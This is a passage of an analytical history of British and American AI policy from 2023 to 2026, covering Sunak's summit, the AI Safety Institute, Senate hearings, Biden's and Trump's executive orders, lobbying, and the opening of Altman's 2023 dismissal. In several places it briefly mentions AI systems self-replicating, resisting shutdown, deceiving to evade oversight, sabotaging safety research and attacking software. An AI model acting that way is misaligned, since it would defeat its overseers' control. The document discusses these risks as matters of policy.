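On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they reported discussing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That is a single phrase in a statement mostly about opportunities and Britain's fitness to lead. But the prime minister was now discussing existential risk with the people building the technology, eight weeks after the white paper had mentioned it as one example in a box.

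The extinction statement appeared six days later. Sunak responded that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter. But his policy on regulation had not changed, and *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch".

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met President Biden in Washington. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* refers to the extinction statement, the warning experts had given the week before. It also includes praise from Hassabis and Amodei, news that the American company Palantir would base its European AI work in Britain, and a claim that leaving the European Union allowed the country to act faster.

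On 18 June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run the taskforce and changed its emphasis. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first and left out the public-service pilots. Reuters' *Tech entrepreneur Hogarth will head UK's AI taskforce* (2023) described it only as a taskforce to look at AI's safety risks, a description that would have fitted it poorly in April. In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, "frontier" meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

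### Hogarth's essay

Hogarth had become widely known two months before his appointment, when the *Financial Times* published his essay *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), reportedly the most-read story on the newspaper's website for a time. In it, he described a dinner in London at which he asked a prominent researcher how far away AGI was. The man replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth went home thinking about his four-year-old, and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight.

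He wrote as an insider who had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He had also signed the pause letter. In 2021 he and a colleague had counted fewer than 100 people working on alignment at the main laboratories. Alignment researchers made up about 2% of DeepMind's staff and 7% of OpenAI's.

Hogarth proposed what he called "the Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks. Experts would build the most powerful AI there and could release it only once it was provably safe. Trying to build it elsewhere would be illegal. He wanted the facility run like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where governments do the research and nobody seeks a profit. He thought present and future harms overlapped and that governments should deal with both.

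The weakest part of the essay is its title phrase. Hogarth first describes AGI as a system that can do any task humans can, then says he will call it "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligence able to transform the world around it. By using one name for both, he assumes that AGI would quickly become superintelligence, which is one of the main questions in dispute. A LessWrong reader who liked the essay thought the phrase gave critics an easy target.

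Hogarth thought it would probably take a catastrophe to make governments pay attention. Two months later, the British government gave him a job with a £100 million budget. As a condition, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. Britain never tried to adopt his proposals to outlaw dangerous research outside an Island or to use access to chips as a means of control.

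### Why the emphasis changed

Several writers at the time credited the extinction statement. Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) recalled policymakers "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit. The statement probably helped bring about the summit, since the government cited it in the announcement. But it cannot explain the words "existential threats" on 24 May, because it was not yet public.

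Earlier alarm about AI might explain them, since the pause letter, Hogarth's essay and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google all came before the Downing Street meeting and received heavy newspaper coverage. Any effect took time. On 24 April, eleven days after the essay and almost four weeks after the letter, the government was still presenting the taskforce mainly as a way to build and adopt AI.

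The laboratory heads' access to Sunak is the explanation that best fits the dates. Existential threats entered the prime minister's public statements through a meeting with three laboratory heads who were about to sign the extinction statement. They may already have agreed to sign, in which case the statement's backers influenced Sunak before it was published. The meeting's joint text does not record who raised the subject, and officials may have put it on the agenda.

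Access is also the basis of the charge of regulatory capture. The companies promised Britain early or priority access to their models, and they benefited from a government that treated the danger as a matter for research and diplomacy. But ministers had decided against new laws in March, before Sunak met the three executives. He therefore did not give up strict regulation to please them; at most, they gave him no reason to reconsider the March decision.

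A fourth explanation is the influence of advisers linked to effective altruism. Its best-known version is Laurie Clarke's Politico article from that September, "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans", which the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* cites. Three of the four organisations that joined the taskforce as partners that month, including the Center for AI Safety, had received money from the movement's donors. David Krueger, who had initiated the extinction statement, advised on the research programme and held a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had urged people at an effective altruism conference in June to take jobs in government. A government spokesperson denied that the movement had influenced policy and said Clifford was not part of its core.

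Most of these appointments came after the change they are supposed to explain. Haydn Belfield, an effective altruist at the Cambridge centre, pointed out that groups like his had lobbied ministers for years, and he doubted that they had become any better at it. The network helps explain whom the government hired once it wanted to work on extreme risks, since few other people had studied them. Even then, its influence was limited. The seven-member advisory board described in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, but also three national security officials, one of them the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. These officials had their own reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

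Sunak also wanted Britain to have influence abroad. Ministers had already said in the March white paper that the country must continue to lead the international conversation on AI. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, promoted the summit at the UN General Assembly, where he said governments must understand AI and "contain its risks", according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. The United States had most of the leading companies and the European Union was writing a detailed law, but no country had yet made testing for extreme risks its speciality. A summit and an institute could put Britain ahead in that field, while a domestic law would have drawn much less notice abroad. The ambition for influence therefore explains the form of Britain's response, though not why the change came in May, since the ambition was there all along.

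### Sunak's speech

On 26 October Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London, and the government published its analysis of the risks. According to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, officials said they could not rule out that AI would pose an "existential threat". In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) discussed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, fraud and child abuse before raising the possibility of humanity losing control of a superintelligence. He quoted the extinction statement in full, then told people not to lose sleep over it and said some experts thought it would never happen.

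Sunak still shared the white paper's view that this outcome was improbable, calling it "unlikely". In March his government had treated the low probability as a reason to keep watch, but in October he argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had a responsibility to act. Huw Price later made the same argument against the editors of *Nature*.

Sunak said that only the companies were testing the safety of AI, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws about something they did not fully understand. He would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models.

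His point about ignorance was fair in 2023, when even the developers could not predict what a new model would be able to do. But the institute had no legal power to demand a model, so the companies could still choose which ones to hand over. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, also saw a diplomatic risk. If the United States and the EU agreed on strict rules, a country without any might have little say in them.

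### The guest list and the agenda

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The organisers limited attendance to about 100 participants and the agenda to two risks from frontier AI: misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over advanced systems.

More than 100 civil society organisations objected to the Bletchley Park summit two days before it opened. Their open letter, which the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group helped to coordinate, appears in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). They complained that the government had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, they called the summit a "closed-door event" preoccupied with remote risks from systems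 "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress said AI was already deciding who gets hired and fired, while working people had no place in the discussions.

In Amnesty International's *Global/UK* (2023), Damini Satija pointed out that Sunak had just promoted the use of AI to catch benefit fraudsters. He had listed this among the technology's benefits in his speech about risk. Amnesty, which has documented how such systems can wrongly accuse poor people, saw it as an example of the harm the summit was leaving out.

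The organisers had answered this objection in advance. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they wrote that they did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or the loss of jobs to automation. Other forums were dealing with these, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and a G7 process begun in Hiroshima, and the white paper covered them at home. A two-day meeting has to leave things out, and no comparable forum then existed for loss of control. But the answer is much weaker for Britain itself, because the white paper's principles had no legal force and gave no new protection to, for example, a worker rejected by biased software. The narrow agenda also does not explain why the guest list included the companies' executives but so few of the people affected by their products.

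### What the governments agreed

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted a draft that Bloomberg obtained two weeks before the summit. The final version is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

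| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic" | "serious, even catastrophic" |
| Source of the harm | models' "most dangerous capabilities" | models' "most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

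The negotiators kept the word "catastrophic" but dropped the description of machines seeking power. That description put Bostrom's instrumental convergence, the most distinctive part of the extinction argument, into diplomatic language. The final text does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction". It does call fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important", so the declaration covered the critics' subjects even though they were a small part of the agenda. The declaration committed its signatories to little, but it was unusual for the United States and China to sign the same warning about AI.

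The government reported the practical results in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Companies made a voluntary agreement to support independent testing of their next models, before and after release. Seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, published their safety policies. Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science, an idea Sunak had borrowed from the UN's climate panel. The government acknowledged that participants disagreed about which risks should come first.

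Sunak ended the summit by interviewing Elon Musk, and did not challenge his prediction that work would become optional. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, found the conversation "oddly deferential", but judged the summit's results to be near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. The summit had been called partly because of a warning about extinction, but Gill noted that the main television news concentrated on driverless cars and possible cancer cures. He thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead, and that its influence might already have passed its peak. The United States had announced its own safety institute that same week.

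### The institute and later summits

The AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November 2023 with the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute*. It took over the taskforce's safety research, while the work of finding uses for AI and building British capability stayed in the technology department, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The government had thus separated the taskforce's original purpose, set in April, from the safety work Hogarth brought in. Ministers also kept their approach to regulation. In their February 2024 response to the consultation on *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, they cited the institute as an achievement but still proposed no immediate law.

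The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, also focused on safety. According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), governments agreed to form a network of safety institutes, and companies from four regions of the world made safety commitments. The theme changed with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where France gave much more attention to investment and the public benefits of AI. Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. India held an AI Impact Summit a year later.

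Days after the Paris summit, the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised that the institute would study everything from bias to the most extreme risks. Ministers now said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute dropped the ethics camp's subjects but continued research on loss of control, although the new name is sometimes taken as a retreat from the concerns of 2023.

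Labour's wider policy was about growth. Before the 2024 election, it had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but its main statement on AI in January 2025 was the AI Opportunities Action Plan. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) called the plan's language "a peculiar mix of bullish and deferential" and warned that its approach could strengthen the large technology companies' monopolies.

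The AI Security Institute has outlasted the politics that produced it, and by mid-2026 it belonged to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. Its research ranged from flattery by chatbots to whether models would sabotage safety research. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. It also ran the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, so its work now carries some of the risks it was set up to study.

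Andy Burnham became prime minister that month. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and they treated such access as a source of national power. They worried less about extinction than about whether Britain could use the best AI at all, given that a few American and Chinese companies control it. The government has also offered £100 million to buy technology from British AI companies that could improve public services (UK government, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*). The taskforce had the same sum in April 2023, for much the same purpose.

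## Washington: hearings, the executive order and the reaction against it

American politicians took up AI in the same months as the British, but many of them were thinking about social media companies, which Congress had let grow for two decades with very few rules. Senators of both parties now considered that a mistake. Their regret, the rivalry with China and the ethics camp's work on civil rights influenced American policy at least as much as the extinction warnings did. President Biden responded to all of these concerns in an executive order of October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, but by the summer of 2026 his administration was intervening in the release of individual AI models.

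### The White House meeting and Altman's testimony

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the chief executives of Microsoft and Google, and Biden joined them briefly. The administration also announced $140 million for seven new AI research institutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology’s Risks*. The White House (2023) account of the meeting listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. It included nothing like the "existential threats" mentioned three weeks later in a statement that Altman and Amodei issued with Rishi Sunak.

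Altman testified on 16 May before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches in the Senate.

Altman suggested that the government license and test models above some threshold of capability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He gave more detail when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, a set of safety tests, and audits by independent experts (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified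 to run the scheme, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

The licences would not have applied to anything OpenAI was selling. Altman told Mazie Hirono of Hawaii that present models did not need a licensing agency, and that he wanted one because the industry was heading towards AGI. He told Jon Ossoff of Georgia that the easiest dividing line would be the amount of computation used to train a model, though he would have preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Either way, he wanted small companies, researchers and open-source developers to be exempt.

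Kennedy's question touched on extinction. Blumenthal had raised it earlier by reading out Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman machine intelligence, but then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the pause letter, pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman answered that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that he mostly avoided specifics. He had a better opportunity than any doomer to explain the extinction argument to Congress but did not take it. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement.

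The senators asked far more about other subjects. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet telling voters where to go if the queue at a polling place was too long, and the reply gave a made-up address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee suspected OpenAI of training a music program on songs by Garth Brooks. Richard Durbin of Illinois said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

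Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and saw no need for a new agency. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Peter Welch, Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported one. But Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules, and Congress has never created the agency.

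### The July hearing

On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft, to develop ways to mark AI-generated material, and to study bias and threats to privacy. The list covered some of the concerns of both the safety camp and the ethics camp.

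Four days later Blumenthal called these promises "unspecific and unenforceable", at a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In May he had called the loss of jobs his biggest nightmare. Now he also spoke of AI that copied itself or resisted attempts to turn it off, and said that many experts had mentioned an existential threat, though he still counted lost jobs among the worst dangers. This change is one of the clearer effects of that spring's warnings, although he had also just read the written testimony of his three witnesses, Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom had signed the May statement.

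Amodei concentrated on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the specialised knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or on Google. It found that current models could supply some of it, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years. In May 2025, 22 months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, saying it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. His timetable was roughly right, although Anthropic had not established that the model could fill in all the missing pieces.

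Bengio asked for licences and for at least as much spending on safety as on making AI more capable. He also wanted governments to stop companies from publishing more large models, because anyone can cheaply adapt a published model to spread disinformation. Russell recalled that Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would take control. He said humanity had reacted as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and received the automatic reply "Humanity is currently out of the office." He wanted the law to require a switch that would shut down any system that broke into other computers or replicated itself. Congress had still not passed such a law when AI models broke into other computers in 2026.

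Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, was more worried about the companies. He called a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI "the true nightmare", and he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly at least 10%. He and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to ensure people could sue AI companies, and in September they proposed a licensing body, but Congress passed neither.

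### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, wanted senators to learn about AI before they wrote laws. He held the first of his "AI Insight Forums" on 13 September, the day after two more Senate hearings on AI (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). Elon Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives attended the private meeting, along with union and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The agreement meant little, because people who wanted licences and people who wanted light rules with generous subsidies could both say yes.

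Schumer held nine forums on AI. Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark attended the second, eight days after Andreessen published his manifesto. Later forums covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, and one on 6 December was mainly about catastrophic risk. Malo Bourgon of MIRI took part in that one, and Schumer asked the guests for their p(doom), according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*. When Schumer and three colleagues published their conclusions in May 2024, their most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. They left most regulatory questions to the Senate's committees.

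### Biden's executive order

On 30 October 2023 Biden acted without Congress and signed an executive order of more than 100 pages. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain and had seen "plenty more to worry about". The film cannot explain much of the order, which covered nearly every department of the government.

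To deal with the most powerful models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of safety tests. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty probably applied to no model then on the market. Owners also had to report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in

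10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds,

or nearly 12 days. The table gives the main provisions on catastrophic risk, followed by those on present harms.

| Provision | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of safety tests | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| The duty starts at 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Engineered diseases |
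| Owners report very large computing clusters | Undetected training of dangerous models |
| Researchers with federal money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Engineered diseases |
| Agencies give landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors guidance on discrimination | Bias |
| The Department of Labor writes principles for employers | Surveillance at work, lost jobs |
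| The Department of Commerce writes guidance on labelling AI-generated material | Fraud and deception |

Biden's order counts as dangerous a model that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception, though it does not mention extinction. Diplomats left a similar idea out of the Bletchley Declaration that same week.

The provisions on discrimination and employment mostly continued work that had begun before ChatGPT, such as the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The threshold for training runs came more from the debate of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute had suggested measuring models by computation, and in May Altman had suggested the same to Ossoff. The warnings were not the threshold's only cause. The administration had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so officials already treated large amounts of computing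 power as a security matter.

The safety camp got much less than the licences it wanted. A company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model, because Biden had given officials no power to stop it. The White House had not adopted the camp's priorities either. On 1 November, in London for the Bletchley summit, Harris called existential threats profound but said AI was already causing harms that "to many people, also feel existential". The AI Now Institute, which quotes her speech, argues that existential risk often overshadowed present harms in the policy debates of 2023. But it calls Biden's order a bright spot, because the order gave people ways to hold the government to account for its own use of AI.

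### The fellows in Congress

Two weeks before the order, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Schumer's three main colleagues on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries, but critics saw a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to remote dangers and so delay rules that would restrain AI companies now.

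Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is hard to reconcile with the funder's own website, where Open Philanthropy (2022) lists a grant of $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellows. It made the grant in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, so the programme was not a response to the public debate, though the fellows were well placed when it began.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new non-profit, had since taken over the programme. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had always run it independently of Open Philanthropy, that Horizon took no positions on policy, and that fellows and their hosts chose their own work. One fellow had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. He added that Horizon had other donors and refused money from anyone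 who wanted to influence particular policies.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that fellows were following instructions, but it does not address the subtler worry that a programme influences policy through the people it selects. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, where Zwetsloot had once worked as a contractor. He argued that former employees of AI companies can be among their sharpest critics, which is true of some.

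Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, about 26 times as much, according to Lazzaro. The comparison slightly understates Horizon's relative influence on AI policy, because the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI and their lobbyists did not work inside senators' offices.

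### Had the safety camp captured policy?

By March 2024 the complaint had grown. The Daily Beast reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the government, had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy and heavily shaped Biden's order. The site had apparently first claimed that RAND drafted the order, and issued a correction. It also objected that officials wanted to give a senior job at the new American AI Safety Institute to Paul Christiano, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% once AI reached human level. It added that a report paid for by the State Department had proposed prison for people who developed AI without authorisation.

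RAND's part in the order is the strongest evidence for the charge of capture, because a think tank with a large grant from one interested donor was helping to write public policy. But the results do not look like capture. The government did not adopt the prison terms. Schumer promised the Safety Institute $10 million, compared with the $32 billion a year he wanted for innovation. Biden had asked the Department of Commerce whether to restrict open models, and in July 2024 it advised against doing so for the time being.

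Congress did not pass the ethics camp's rules either, but talk of extinction was probably not the reason. Congress had been failing to pass a national privacy law since long before most senators had heard such talk, and at the May hearing Blackburn and Chris Coons both complained that it still had not passed one.

The accelerationist investors lobbied more openly. Four days after the order, Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Yann LeCun and others wrote to Biden that the order's definition of a dangerous model would burden small companies and open-source developers. In practice, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations exempted nearly all of them. In December Horowitz announced that Andreessen Horowitz would support candidates who shared its view of technology and oppose those who did not, whatever their other policies. Horizon at least claimed to be neutral, while Andreessen Horowitz was asking for specific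 laws that would affect its investments.

In July 2024 Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump. They objected to Biden's approach to AI, his policies on cryptocurrency and a proposed tax on unrealised gains. That month's Republican platform promised to repeal the executive order because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas".

### Revocation and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

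Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which was a loss for both camps. Developers no longer had to report large training runs, and agencies lost their instructions on discrimination. Three days later he told officials to find and remove other policies that hindered American AI. The AI Safety Institute survived, but officials dropped "safety" from its name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the administration asked it to test advanced models for national security risks, which continued some of the work begun under Biden.

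Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who wanted as little regulation as possible. In November 2025 he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors linked to effective altruism. Sacks called this funding "propaganda money" and cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on both AI's enormous potential and its unprecedented risks.

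The sum is plausible, since Open Philanthropy's $336 million for AI safety and the $665 million cryptocurrency gift to the Future of Life Institute already come to about $1 billion. But much of Open Philanthropy's money paid for technical research, and the $665 million is what the institute received, not what it spent on persuasion.

The poll does not support Sacks. The polling company Ipsos had found nearly the same gap in a survey published in January 2022, when 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. So American opinion became slightly more favourable during the years when propaganda was supposedly turning people against AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

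The critics quoted in Politico had accused the safety camp of helping the companies avoid regulation, whereas Sacks accused it of wanting too much regulation. Conservative publications also wrote about the fellows. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes Horizon's links to the movement as deep. It also notes that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour controls on chip exports to China, which gave the safety camp some allies in a hostile administration.

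### State laws and the midterms

With no federal AI law, the states wrote their own, and the industry wanted Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the plan in July by 99 votes to 1, the accelerationists' worst defeat in Congress. Blackburn, who had questioned Altman about Garth Brooks, led the final move against it because she thought it would leave musicians and children unprotected. Many state officials of both parties also objected to losing their powers, and fear of extinction played little part in the defeat.

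In December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered too burdensome, and asked Sacks to help draft a federal law that would override most state rules but not those on child safety. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the dispute continued in Congress and in the 2026 elections.

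Leading the Future, the political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. It copied the methods of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that the same investors had helped finance in 2024. Leading the Future's first declared target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety law in New York and was running for Congress. In its early advertisements, the fund attacked him over work that Palantir, his former employer, had done for the immigration authorities, which suggests that its strategists did not expect to win votes by defending AI.

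On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Sacks had warned about philanthropists, but this money came from an AI company. The Democrats won the midterms that November, but the result is weak evidence of either fund's influence, because both had supported candidates from both parties.

### The turn of June 2026

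Five months before the vote, the Trump administration had itself begun to control the most powerful models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Trump explicitly said it did not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

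In 2023, Graham told Altman that an agency should be able to grant and revoke licences, and Altman agreed. They were discussing an agency created by Congress, and Altman wanted it to use defined safety tests and outside auditors. The Trump administration instead relied on export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. This suggests that national security influenced the administration more than the open letters of 2023 did. Testing before release is the clearest holdover from 2023. The companies had agreed to it at the White House in July of that year and again at Bletchley.

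In early November the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials test models for the loss of control that Bengio and Russell warned the Senate about, or only for how an enemy might use them.

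## The dismissal of Sam Altman, told as a fight between two camps

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back. Within a day of the dismissal, reporters and investors were describing it as a battle between doomers and accelerationists. The directors had said only that Altman was not candid with them, and most of what has come out since, much of it under oath, supports their explanation.

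### How four people could dismiss him

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary to raise money for computing. The non-profit's board controlled both. Its directors' duty was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", rather than to serve shareholders as directors of an ordinary company do. Most were independent and owned no shares, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced Altman's departure. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion for a 49% stake, according to The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only minutes before Altman did.

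The board had shrunk to six people after several directors left in 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He and the three outsiders held four of the six votes.

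### Five days in November

The directors announced on the Friday that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned within hours.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply had some logic, since a charity set up to make a technology safe might serve that purpose by closing a company that built it. But she was speaking to people who had spent years building the company, and they soon made the remark public.

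That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the idea but the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other.

On Sunday Altman went back to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Murati tried to rehire him. The directors instead replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

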